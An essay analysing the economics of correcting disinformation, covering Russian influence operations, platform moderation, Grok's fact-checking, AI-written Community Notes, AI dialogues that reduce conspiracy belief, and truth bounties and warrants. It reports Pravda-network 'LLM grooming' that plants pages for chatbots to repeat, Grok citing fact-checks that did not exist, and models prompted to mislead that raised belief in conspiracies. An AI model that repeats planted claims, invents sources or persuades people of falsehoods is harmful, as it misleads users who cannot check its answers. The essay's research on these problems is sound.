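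Newspapers make money from attention, and a refutation attracts little unless the lie is already famous. If checking a video takes $600 of staff time and 1,000 visits bring in $10 of advertising, the article needs 60,000 visits to cover its cost. When a story is famous enough for that, rivals can report the finding within the hour. Newsrooms can lower the cost by sharing the work. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes an alliance in which the Associated Press, the fact-checking site Lead Stories and five other newsrooms tracked falsehoods about the midterms. Companies such as Alethea and Graphika sell research on influence operations, but clients who pay for a private warning don't need to correct the public.

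Platforms can remove a post for almost nothing, and they get a small part of the benefit when users trust them more. But removing posts may also lose them revenue. Johnny Midnight, the X account that has published the most Storm-1516 stories, has more than 630,000 followers and a paid badge that makes its posts more visible. X banned it after a Bloomberg inquiry and, according to Meduza, reinstated it a week later without comment.

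X has been tougher on networks of fake accounts. *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that X purged accounts allegedly tied to Iran, China and Russia shortly before the midterms. In August, X had announced that it had removed a much larger network of about 200,000 accounts, which it traced to China. *X Uncovers 200,000 Chinese Bot Accounts as State-Linked Influence Networks Persist* (Zhang, 2026) reports that only about 200 of them had posted material meant to sway the American debate over AI and energy, and that X did not explain what the rest were for. In January, X's head of product had estimated that the Chinese government held 5 to 10 million old accounts. If the network came from that stock, X removed 2 to 4 per cent of those accounts. Such purges matter less against Storm-1516, because its influencers are mostly real people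 with real audiences.

Governments can pay for corrections out of taxes, like the council in the invented town. In October 2024, American agencies attributed a Storm-1516 video of supposed ballot destruction to Russia the day after it appeared. The Trump administration then dismantled much of this capacity. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the successor to the State Department's Global Engagement Center two months later. The federal cybersecurity agency did not respond when the Associated Press asked about the videos of October 2026. Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, warned the public instead by describing a classified report to journalists.

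Supporters of the cuts saw these offices as a route to censorship, and their concern about giving a government the job of correcting speech was reasonable. A government may also have a stake in which lies are corrected. A president has less to gain from exposing a lie about the other party's candidates, and the public will suspect a correction that helps the president's own candidates. France has a permanent agency for this work, and its report on Storm-1516 supplied much of the evidence that the Clemson team used.

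Publications and reputation give researchers enough incentive to do the work, but not to do it in time. The Clemson paper appeared 20 months after the last week it covers. Researchers can also face retaliation. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) describes how a State Department official leaked documents in 2026 to portray a Stanford-led project on election rumours in 2020, which DiResta helped to run, as a censorship proxy. DiResta contrasts this with the welcome given to X's announcement about the Chinese network. For researchers, r therefore depends on whose falsehoods they expose.

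### What AI has changed

The clearest measured change is in output. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) studied DCWeekly, a fake news site with ties to Russia, before and after its operators started using AI. According to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, which describes the team's analysis of nearly 23,000 articles, output doubled and the articles remained as persuasive as before. So AI cut the cost per article. More articles bring in more readers only if somebody distributes them, and Storm-1516 pays influencers to do that.

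AI has also made it easier to fake a person. The campaign hires actors and, according to Linvill, uses AI to replace their faces, and a synthetic newsreader's voice now costs almost nothing. But Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, called the Brown video "fairly low-tech". It spread because it looked like local television. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that Russian imitation of Western news brands rose 850 per cent in a year. That figure measures how much the operators produce, not how many people they fool.

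AI companies can see how some influence operations use their models. In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that had used its Claude model to run more than 100 fake social media accounts and to decide when each should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of their posts went viral. Two months later OpenAI's lead investigator, Ben Nimmo, told NPR that the operations he studied had not generally got more engagement by using AI. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that Russian operatives had used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, which linked Russia to campaigns that nobody had previously traced to it (Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*).

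AI companies can report only the users they catch on their own models. *How AI-Driven Influence Operations Attack Ukraine* (Vlahčević Lisinski, 2026) describes Russia using Chinese AI to spread falsehoods about the war, and when operators download a model and run it themselves, no company can notice. The companies' reports are therefore weak evidence of how much AI-made propaganda exists, but better evidence that much of it finds no audience, since the operations the companies caught were using some of the best models available.

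### Falsehoods planted for AI assistants

Some propaganda is now aimed at AI systems. People increasingly ask AI assistants questions, and many assistants search the web before answering, so a false page can reach people who never visit it. The Pravda network, a group of Russian-aligned websites, published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, although few people read them. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a research group, suggested that the network's real target was the software that collects text for AI models, and called the practice "LLM grooming". The Hanover Institute, a fake research body that came to light in August 2026, offered assistants a source that sounded authoritative rather than a large volume of articles.

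Researchers disagree about how much the Pravda network matters. In March 2025, NewsGuard put 15 of the network's false claims to ten chatbots, which repeated them 33 per cent of the time. Maxim Alyukov and colleagues, in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025), tested four chatbots and found false claims in only 5 per cent of the answers. About 8 per cent of the answers mentioned the network's sites or similar ones, mostly to debunk them.

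Much of the gap probably comes from the kinds of questions asked. NewsGuard asks about each claim in three ways: neutrally, in words that assume it is true, and as someone who wants help spreading it. The second and third kinds each make up a third of NewsGuard's questions but a smaller share of ordinary users' questions. Alyukov's team also found that the network's sites turned up mainly in data voids, where reliable outlets had published little.

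*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), commissioned by the Global Disinformation Index, looked only at such gaps, using topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated false or contested claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70 per cent of 128 answers, and Mistral Large in 71 per cent. Because of how the topics were chosen, those figures don't apply to questions in general. They support Alyukov's explanation and show that the problem can be severe where it occurs. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) reported that assistants were still citing such material in July.

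The remedy depends on the explanation. If the number of planted pages corrupts the models, AI companies should filter their training data. If the problem is that too few accurate pages compete with them, someone has to write more, and the profit test suggests that few people will. An article refuting an obscure falsehood has almost no readers and earns almost nothing, even if assistants draw on it for years. GDI suggests blocking a regularly updated list of hostile sites, which would be cheaper. But new sites can appear faster than they are added to the list, and whoever maintains it decides which sources count as hostile.

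A false answer in a private chat is also harder to correct than a false post, because nobody else sees it and no fact-checker can reply. Only the AI company can fix it for everyone, and it has a commercial reason to do so if users would leave over wrong answers. But a user who asks about an obscure topic and has no other source to compare may never find out that the answer was wrong.

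## AI systems that write corrections

The AI models that propagandists use to make falsehoods cheaply can also check claims cheaply. A chatbot that searches the web can compare sources and write a reply within minutes. In the profit test, this lowers c, the cost of checking, sometimes almost to zero. It does not obviously change k, the share of the gain that the corrector keeps, or q, the chance that readers see and believe the correction in time. The platform X is the best place to study these effects because its AI-written notes and its chatbot's replies are both public.

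### Asking Grok whether a post is true

Since March 2025, X users have been able to reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" and get a public answer from Grok, the chatbot that X's parent company makes. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) counted more than 1.5 million such requests in English to Grok and Perplexity, a rival assistant, between February and September 2025.

Grok answers quickly, but its answers reach few people. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025. Grok's median response time was under three minutes, whereas the first displayed Community Note on a post took a median of 21 hours. But the median request to verify a post came about six hours after the post, and the median reply from Grok had 44 views and no likes.

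Grok's accuracy is harder to state, because professional fact-checkers often disagree with one another. In the first version of their study, Renault and colleagues found that Grok's ratings of 100 posts matched those of professionals 54.5 per cent of the time. The professionals agreed with one another only 64.0 per cent of the time, so the first figure does not mean that Grok was wrong about almost half the posts. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that a later version of the study used 188 posts and found that the Grok-3 model agreed with the professionals about as often as they agreed with one another, at 57.9 and 59.3 per cent respectively. By that measure, Grok does about as well as another fact-checker would.

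Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026. Of the 29,294 original posts that were still online, 3.3 per cent carried a displayed note and 84 per cent had no note of any kind. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it called 51.4 per cent true. The researchers checked a sample of these verdicts with Perplexity, which agreed with about four in five.

About half the posts that people doubted were therefore probably accurate. Community Notes doesn't help those doubters, because X never displays notes that confirm a post, although contributors wrote 2,981 of them on the sampled posts. Grok does answer the doubters, but a wrong answer can turn a true belief into a false one. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) found that an earlier chatbot's fact-checks could make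 people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. Readers often can't check Grok's verdicts, because only 30 per cent of its answers in the 2026 sample named a source or gave a link.

### Checking before anyone has the facts

AI mostly makes it easier to find evidence that somebody has already published, and in the first hours of a war or an election scandal there may be none. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 posts from June 2025 and found that Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers about the fighting. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), on this year's conflict in the Middle East, found that Grok missed some manipulated images but at other times answered correctly and cited professional fact-checkers.

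Weak sources can also mislead an AI system. *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*, an article on the website That's Nonsense, describes users asking Grok about footage that the American channel MSNBC had used in October 2025. Grok wrongly dated the video to 2017, citing "multiple fact-checks" that did not exist and a Community Note that had only been proposed, had not passed a vote and included no evidence for the date. Two days later, Grok gave the right year.

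*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) explains why better models would only partly solve this. DiResta's bot drafts Community Notes about American elections. State and local election websites often block automated visitors, and officials may post an explanation on a social network that the bot can't read. The bot has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same information. Its c is close to zero only because somebody else has already paid to find out what happened. Many of these journalists and fact-checkers work for organisations that have just lost income from Meta. Readers who get the answer from Grok also have less reason to visit those organisations' sites.

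### AI-written Community Notes

In September 2025 X began letting outsiders run AI programs that write Community Notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, who run the scheme for X, describe how it works:

1. **Entry.** A new program writes at least 50 test notes. Software checks that their links work, that they are not abusive and that they address the post's claims without adding opinions.
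2. **Supply.** X gives the program a list of posts that users have questioned, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok.
3. **Submission.** The program submits notes up to a daily quota, which rises to 500 if enough of them succeed.
4. **Rating.** Volunteers rate the notes, and X applies the same display rule as it does to notes written by people.

For three months from November 2025, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI program that wrote corrective notes on X posts (*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*). It published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. X displayed 13.1 per cent of the AI notes and 18.0 per cent of the human ones. However, the AI notes started late, because the program could see a post only after enough users had flagged it. They received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, and X's formula favours notes with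 many ratings.

When the researchers compared individual ratings instead, the AI notes did better. On a scale from 0 to 1, left-leaning and neutral raters scored them about 0.10 higher than human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. This gap matters because a note needs support from both sides. Raters thought the AI notes were better sourced and less argumentative, but more often judged them unnecessary, typically because the program had corrected a joke. Ratings measure approval, so they don't directly show which notes were more accurate.

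AI systems wrote 5 to 10 per cent of displayed notes in the first months, according to Columbia Journalism Review, and about 18 per cent in early January 2026, according to Indicator. By June, X's own program, the Community Writer, accounted for 52 per cent by itself. That month it drafted about 240,000 notes and submitted about 40,000, of which X displayed about 3,600. X also lets volunteers improve notes Grok drafts, a feature that *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) dates to February.

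### If checking were free

Suppose 1,000 false posts appear on a platform in a month, and each would cost its readers $10,000 in total. Four fifths of the damage has happened by the time a note appears, so a displayed note saves $2,000. The writer gets satisfaction worth a thousandth of that, or $2. Checking a post takes $5 worth of time, nobody retaliates, and the volunteer raters only have time to get 50 notes displayed. The second column shows the result if AI makes checking free and the raters' time stays the same.

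| | Checking costs $5 | Checking is free |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 500 | 1,000 |
| Notes displayed | 50 | 50 |
| Chance of display (q) | 10 per cent | 5 per cent |
| Writer's expected gain | $0.20 | $0.10 |
| Writer's expected profit | −$4.80 | +$0.10 |
| Saving to the public | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Writing a note now passes the profit test, but readers are no better off. The only gain is the $2,500 worth of time that volunteers used to spend checking. Publishing the same 50 notes sooner, while half the damage was still avoidable, would raise the saving to $250,000.

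Raters' time is scarce on X too. A note needs about ten ratings before it can appear, and more than half of the undecided notes had fewer. But X's program uses that time unusually well, withholding notes it predicts will fail and deleting others after a few bad ratings. In June its notes received 22 per cent of all ratings and made up 52 per cent of the displayed notes. Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes displayed each day was 86 per cent higher in September 2026 than a year earlier, before AI writers joined, though they did not rule out other causes. The example's fixed limit is therefore probably too pessimistic for claims on which the two camps can agree.

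Partisan claims are different. When the Associated Press updated its vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election, influencers presented the changing numbers as proof of rigging against the candidate Spencer Pratt. Elon Musk, who controls X, amplified the allegation. Fact-checkers quickly published refutations, and both people and AI programs submitted notes. According to DiResta, none of the notes got enough support to appear. Even if they had all been correct and free to produce, they would not have raised q.

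Grok may also be driving away the volunteers the notes depend on. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used activity in the three months before Grok's launch on X to project activity in the three months after. The numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. As with Weibo's payments, the estimate depends on the projected trend being accurate.

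X could itself increase the reach of notes. Musk said in July that X would send users direct messages about posts that receive a note (Campbell, 2026, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*).

### Talking people out of a false belief

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether evidence could persuade 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the model's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

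*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why the conversation worked by changing one feature at a time in two experiments with 2,193 people. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, starting at about 81 on average.

| Version | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Original conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
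| AI's answers about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Original conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Removing the evidence was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more, so it can't rank the other versions. The single message kept an estimated 79 per cent of the effect. This is the most useful result for anyone hoping to correct falsehoods at scale, because a message, unlike a conversation, can be placed under a post.

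These gains come from a lower c. The researchers suggest that people could do as well if they had the same evidence, but nobody knows the counterarguments to every theory a stranger might raise. The experiments did not face the problem of reach, because participants had signed up for a study and could hardly avoid the rebuttal. On X, somebody has to ask Grok first, and people who are certain of a falsehood have little reason to ask.

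The method still works soon after an event, but less strongly. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited people who believed conspiracy theories in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Conversations with the model lowered belief by about 7 points more than chatting about an unrelated topic, and about 6 points more than reading a list of known facts. In the Trump case, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model used fewer factual arguments and more often urged people to wait for evidence.

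Liars can also use language models to persuade people. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models prompted to mislead raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much, on average, as models prompted to debunk lowered it. A later correction could undo the increase. When the models complied with the instruction, debunking had about three times as much effect as promoting the theory on what people were willing to post, so correctors may have an advantage in public argument. But lower costs help both sides, and a liar who profits from the belief can afford more conversations than a volunteer can.

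### Who pays, and who decides what is true

Li and Bakker's budget for AI services determined how many notes their program could write. For her bot to use evidence that X's engineers can get free, DiResta would have to pay X for access to posts, or pay for Grok. She describes running the bot as "paying to correct the lies that other people get paid to post". In the profit test, c has fallen for everyone, but k has stayed close to zero for outsiders, so even a small bill can be too much.

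X can afford to offer free checking because it gets some of the benefit. Notes make the site more trustworthy, and Grok's public answers advertise the chatbot. But when demand is high, X lets only paying subscribers get replies from Grok, so checking can stop being free when a rumour is spreading fastest. The notes programme was supposed to take decisions about misinformation away from the company. However, DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, written with the editors of Indicator, reports that six accounts run by X wrote more than 90 per cent of all AI notes in September and 55 per cent of all displayed notes.

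A company that owns the network, the chatbot and most of the note writers has its own interests in which claims they present as true. Musk himself spreads claims that need correcting. Miller and colleagues answer that volunteers still decide which notes appear, that X's program follows the same rules as everyone else's, and that anyone can inspect its code. These safeguards help against false notes but do less about missing ones, because volunteers can't approve a note that nobody has drafted, and outsiders may lack the money to draft it.

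Grok's verdicts so far do not appear to favor its owner's politics. Renault and colleagues found that both Grok and Perplexity rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning ones, as professional fact-checkers had in earlier research. But an owner can change a model quickly, and readers already take the owner into account. Renault and colleagues also showed AI fact-checks to 1,592 Americans, whose beliefs became more accurate by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checks. Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to verdicts they knew came from Grok, but not to those they knew came from Perplexity.

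## Truth bounties, truth warrants and whistleblower awards

DiResta pays to correct lies that other people get paid to post. Several schemes would instead make whoever is responsible for a falsehood pay the person who exposes it. With truth bounties and truth warrants, speakers put up the money in advance, though so far these schemes exist mainly as proposals and experiments. Whistleblower awards take the money from the wrongdoer afterwards, and American law has offered them since the Civil War.

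### Money behind a claim

A truth bounty is an offer to pay anyone who shows that a statement is false, much as the curl project offered bounties for faults in its own code. The Carbolic Smoke Ball Company made an early offer of this kind in 1891, when it promised £100 to anyone who used its device as directed and still caught influenza. It also announced that it had deposited £1,000 with a bank. Louisa Carlill used the ball, caught influenza, and had to sue to get her £100.

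In Arbel and Gilbert (2024), in *Truth Bounties*, two American law professors propose the same arrangement for news and online posts. It would work in five steps:

1. **Deposit.** A writer pledges money behind a story, and a third party holds it. A large publisher could pay an insurer instead, and the insurer would cover any loss.
2. **Display.** An icon tells readers that the story has a bounty, whether anyone has challenged it, and who won.
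3. **Challenge.** Anyone can pay a fee and submit evidence that the story is false, within a period such as a year.
4. **Judgment.** Private arbitrators decide.
5. **Payment.** If the story is false, the challenger collects the bounty. Otherwise the writer gets the deposit back.

The fee is meant to deter baseless challenges. Arbel and Gilbert suggest setting it at a single-digit percentage of the bounty, according to Harper and Bambauer's *100% Guaranteed (Not a Guarantee)* (2026). With a $1,000 bounty and a $50 fee, a person who challenges true stories at random roughly breaks even if the arbitrators wrongly uphold one challenge in twenty. If they err more often than that, the fee is too low.

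The economist Marshall Van Alstyne has developed a similar device for social networks and advertising, called the truth warrant. A speaker deposits money behind a claim and forfeits it if a challenger shows that the claim is false. Van Alstyne (2023) combines the economics of pollution with that of guarantees, in which a seller who knows the goods are sound can afford a guarantee that would be too expensive for a cheat. In the fuller version of the scheme, the deposit grows with the audience, and a randomly chosen jury of users settles disputes. *A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the challenger also stake as much as the speaker, and that the jury and the winner share the loser's money.

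None of this has got far outside universities. Arbel and Gilbert set up a non-profit called Pledged, but Gilbert described "a chicken-and-egg problem" to the University of Virginia School of Law, because the system is expensive to start and people won't use one they don't know or trust.

### Sharing news with a deposit at stake

The best evidence on truth warrants comes from *Truth Warrants* (Nichols, 2025), a Boston University thesis with three experiments on 5,277 people. In the first, 1,490 social media users decided whether to share each of 20 headlines. To imitate a platform that rewards attention, Nichols paid them 5 cents for sharing an interesting headline and took away 5 cents for sharing a boring one, whether or not it was true. One group could only share or not share. A second could also mark a headline as true, at no risk. A third could also mark a headline as true, but gained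 10 cents if the marked headline was true and lost 10 cents if it was false.

The table shows roughly what share of the headlines each group passed on, worked back from the differences and ratios in the thesis.

| | True headlines shared | False headlines shared |
|---|---|---|
| No warrants | 34% | 44% |
| Free warrants | 45% | 45% |
| Warrants with money at stake | 59% | 36% |

Warrants reduced the sharing of false headlines only when people had money at stake. Those people were also more careful with headlines they didn't warrant. Of the five false but interesting headlines, they shared about 1.4 without a warrant, compared with 1.95 in the free-warrant group, although each one shared would have earned them 5 cents.

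The third experiment had more mixed results. Nichols included a group that got no payment for sharing anything. The warrant group shared about 1.48 true headlines for every false one, compared with 1.31 in the unpaid group and 0.70 among people paid only for attention. But the warrant group shared more of both kinds than the unpaid group, 27 points more of the true headlines and 16 points more of the false ones.

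In the second experiment, 2,003 people rated the accuracy of headlines from 1 to 7. A label saying that someone had warranted the headline with money at stake raised ratings of true headlines from 5.05 to 5.41. It also raised ratings of false headlines, from about 2.12 to 2.41, so readers may have trusted the warrants too much. In the third experiment, where the raters had used warrants themselves, the label raised ratings only for true headlines.

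These experiments had no challengers. Nichols picked headlines whose truth was already settled, so the software caught every false warrant. If challengers caught only one in six, a false warrant would cost the sharer 1.7 cents on average instead of 10, less than the 5 cents the sharer would still collect for an interesting headline. The experiments also paid people for warranting the truth, whereas in the real scheme an honest speaker only gets the deposit back.

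### Warrants in a marketplace

*Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025) reports a test with goods instead of news. Each of 250 people shopped for up to seven rounds among seven automated sellers, some of them dishonest, for a total of 5,208 rounds of selling. All the shoppers saw the sellers' ratings, and half also saw which sellers had warranted that their goods were of high quality. A good product was worth 14 to the buyer and cost the seller 6 to make, and a bad one was worth 6 and cost 2. Both sold for 10, or for 12 with a warrant. A cheated buyer could claim the seller's deposit of 8, and the software judged every dispute correctly.

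Warranted products sold about 0.31 more units per round than unwarranted ones in the same market, and their first sale came sooner. The experimenters call this nearly twice the effect of ratings, but they are comparing having a warrant with gaining one rating point, and a seller can gain many points.

Total sales were 11.4 per cent lower in the market with warrants, and buyers ended up worse off. Most of this came from the design, which charged 20 per cent more for warranted goods and gave shoppers no extra money. Some buyers also challenged true claims in the hope of winning the deposit, and lost the fee. The experimenters say that false claims fell, but they had not yet tested whether the fall could be due to chance.

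A shopper learns that a product is bad by using it, so checking takes almost no effort and most cheated buyers have a reason to complain. If only one cheated buyer in six complained, a cheat with a warrant would earn 12 − 2 − 8/6, or about 8.7 per sale, against 6 for an honest seller with a warrant. News is closer to the case where few people complain, because reading a false story doesn't reveal that it is false.

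### Why a deposit does not end lying

Whether a deposit deters liars depends on whether anyone checks. Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, propose a system in which AI agents stake money on their work and anyone can challenge it. They argue that a large enough deposit makes honesty "strictly dominant", meaning that it is the best choice whatever anybody else does. A challenger who checks a claim expects to earn

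P × B − F

where P is the chance that the claim is false, B is the deposit and F is the cost of checking. As long as this is positive, they reason, somebody will check, so no sensible person lies.

Suppose the deposit works and everybody tells the truth. P is then zero, and challengers lose F on each check. They stop checking, and a speaker who notices can lie without penalty. Honesty is therefore not a dominant strategy, and universal honesty is not stable. Shi and Joo miss this because they use one symbol for two probabilities, the chance that a claim is false and the chance that somebody challenges a false claim. The first can be very small, and when it is, the second falls to zero.

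Say that B is $1,000, F is $50, and a lie that nobody catches earns the speaker $200. Lying and checking settle where neither side can do better by changing its habits:

- Challengers break even when P × $1,000 = $50, so 5 per cent of claims are false.
- Speakers gain nothing from lying when the chance of a check, m, satisfies (1 − m) × $200 = m × $1,000, so challengers check one claim in six.

Out of 1,000 claims, 50 are false and challengers check about 167. They catch about eight of the lies, winning just enough to cover their $8,300 in costs, and about 42 go uncaught. If fewer speakers lied, challengers would lose money and check less, and lying would become profitable again. Some lies therefore persist, just as some error persists in market prices in Grossman and Stiglitz's model.

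The next table shows what happens when the deposit or the cost of checking changes.

| Deposit | Cost of a check | Claims that are false | Claims checked | False claims that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $50 | 50% | 67% | 16.7% |
| $1,000 | $50 | 5% | 17% | 4.2% |
| $10,000 | $50 | 0.5% | 2% | 0.49% |
| $1,000 | $5 | 0.5% | 17% | 0.42% |

Making the deposit ten times as large cuts the share of false claims by 90 per cent, but never to zero, and honest speakers must each tie up $10,000. Cheaper checking has the same effect without the larger deposit, which supports Shi and Joo's view that better AI will strengthen such systems, at least for claims where the evidence already exists. A larger gain from lying doesn't change the share of false claims. If an uncaught lie earned $2,000, the share would stay at 5 per cent and challengers would check two claims in three.

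The calculation assumes that every speaker would lie if it were profitable. If only 3 per cent of speakers were willing to lie, a check would win $30 on average and cost $50, so nobody would check and all of the 3 per cent could lie without being caught. If 6 per cent of claims contained innocent errors, checking would always be profitable and challengers would also catch the deliberate lies, but the people who had made innocent errors would bear most of the cost. Competition among challengers matters less. If many challengers decide independently whether to check and only the first to prove a lie collects, some waste their effort, and the share of false claims rises from 5 per cent to about 5.5.

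Shi and Joo suggest an optional solution, "subsidized challengers" who are paid to investigate whether or not it is profitable. If a sponsor promises to check slightly more than one in six claims, chosen at random, lying loses money on average even if everyone else is honest. At $50 a check, this costs about $8.30 per claim. With a $10,000 deposit, the sponsor needs to check only one claim in 51, at about $1 per claim. But the better this deters lying, the fewer forfeited deposits there are to cover the cost, and the sponsor has to keep paying for checks that find nothing. Deposits make corrections much cheaper to fund, but someone other than the challengers still has to fund them.

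### Who judges

All the figures so far are calculated as if the arbiter were always right. Harper and Bambauer doubt that the public would accept any arbiter. Retired judges would bring credibility "but not cheaply", they write, and many people distrust subject experts. Arbiters who control money and reputations also become targets for pressure.

Random juries are the usual answer. Nichols cites research in which juries of ordinary people judged claims about as accurately as experts did, and a jury can mix political camps on purpose. Barbosa and colleagues calculate how hard such a jury would be to rig. If a share p of all potential jurors secretly agree to vote together, the chance that they control a jury of n is at most

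e^(−2n(1/2 − p)²)

If a fifth of the pool colludes, the limit is about 14 per cent for a jury of 11 and less than one in 70 million for a jury of 101. But a large jury is expensive. If 101 jurors shared half of a $1,000 deposit, each would get about $5 for weighing the evidence. The formula also gives no protection as p approaches one half. In a dispute that splits the country evenly, that would happen without a conspiracy, because jurors would vote together out of shared loyalty.

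A speaker who chooses the judges can make a bounty worthless. In August 2021 Mike Lindell, the founder of MyPillow, offered $5 million to anyone who could prove that data he was presenting did not come from the 2020 American election. Entrants had to convince a panel Lindell had picked "to a 100% degree of certainty", according to *Arbitrators Smother the Pillow King*, an account by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Robert Zeidman, a software developer, submitted evidence that the files were not election data. The panel rejected his entry because he had not shown that the files were unrelated to the election. Private arbitrators ordered Lindell to pay, deciding that this reading made the contest meaningless because a newspaper article can also concern the election.

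The Eighth Circuit threw out Zeidman's award in July 2025 (*Zeidman v. Lindell Management LLC*, 2025). According to the law firm Fredrikson, the court held that the arbitrators had used outside evidence to rewrite terms that were already clear. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2026 (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). The rules made it very hard for Lindell to lose the $5 million, though anyone who heard of the offer in 2021 would have taken it as a sign of confidence. Arbel and Gilbert's scheme avoids this problem by giving every bounty the same arbitrators, but only if readers can tell bounties with its icon from home-made offers.

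### Misleading truths, small rewards and indifferent readers

A speaker can mislead people without saying anything false, for example by citing a rising number of cancer deaths without mentioning that the population is ageing. If the pledge covered only literal truth, such a speaker could post a deposit, keep it and gain credibility from the icon. Speakers could instead pledge that a story isn't "materially misleading", a standard that courts already use. Harper and Bambauer think it optimistic to expect ordinary people to apply that standard in a heated dispute, and they expect many to see the system as an elite project for defining fake news. A sensible compromise is to let speakers choose between the two pledges and give each its own icon. Readers would have to learn the difference, and speakers with the most to hide would probably choose the weaker pledge.

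Their second worry is that rewards will be too small. In the invented town, proving the tap water rumour false costs $20,000, so a fixed deposit of $1,000 would attract no challenger even if everybody were sure the rumour was wrong. Van Alstyne's idea of tying the deposit to the size of the audience helps, since a rumour that reaches 50,000 people would require a larger deposit than one that reaches 50.

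News organisations have their own reasons not to pledge money on the accuracy of their stories. Harper and Bambauer point out that a story changes by the hour, so it is unclear which version a pledge would cover, and that newsrooms with shrinking revenue won't want another risk. An insurer could take on much of the risk. A pledge could also give a newsroom a day to correct a mistake without penalty, but a liar would take advantage of that day too, and most of the discussion of a fabricated story can be over within a week.

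They think the biggest obstacle is that many people don't want the truth and prefer news that flatters their side. Gilbert accepts this, and told the University of Virginia School of Law that the system is for people who want the truth but "can't tell the good sources from the bad". Nichols's experiments support the distinction. Moderate participants believed true headlines more when somebody had warranted them, while the most partisan participants did not. But warrants improved what the most partisan participants shared nearly as much as what moderates shared.

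Money can change what people say even when it doesn't change what they believe. In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, competition keeps publishers honest only if enough readers can spot a lie, and an icon marking claims backed by a deposit would let readers do this without checking anything. But speakers whose audiences don't care whether claims are true have no reason to post a deposit, and a voluntary scheme doesn't require them to.

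### Speakers who post nothing

The operators of Storm-1516 would not put money behind a story about Olena Zelenska's jewellery and would post it without a warrant, as they do now. The hope is that the missing warrant would make people doubt the story. Econlib (2016) suggests that once people were used to prizes for proving a speaker wrong, few would believe an accuser who didn't offer one. A reader replied in a comment that audiences enjoy malicious lies as a way of signalling which side they are on, and wouldn't notice whether a prize was on offer.

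The experiments differ on whether people treat a missing warrant as a bad sign. In Nichols's second experiment, readers who knew that sharers could have warranted a headline did not rate a plain "Shared" headline as less accurate than an unlabelled one. In the marketplace experiment, an unwarranted product with no ratings sold only about half as many units as a similar product did where warrants didn't exist. Shoppers were spending their own budget, while readers lost nothing by believing a headline. The marketplace also contained sellers who cheated by design and others who always warranted, so shoppers had good reason to learn quickly to avoid unwarranted products.

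A platform could supply the missing penalty by restricting the reach of posts without deposits. Margolin and Wang's *Creating a Cost to Spread Misinformation on Social Media* proposes letting a post spread only if its author declares that it should and accepts some liability for the harm. The proposal is aimed at users who publish many posts to find the few that go viral. The R Street Institute's *Free-Market Solutions to Misinformation and Disinformation on Social Networks* describes a version in which platforms don't push opinions that lack a warrant into users' feeds without the users' consent.

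Requiring a deposit to reach strangers would hurt Storm-1516 more than a label would. One of its influencers said he received $100 for posting a video. With a deposit of one cent per view, a video with 857,000 views would put $8,570 at risk. A government could afford that, but not for every story, and it would need somebody with a verified identity to post the money.

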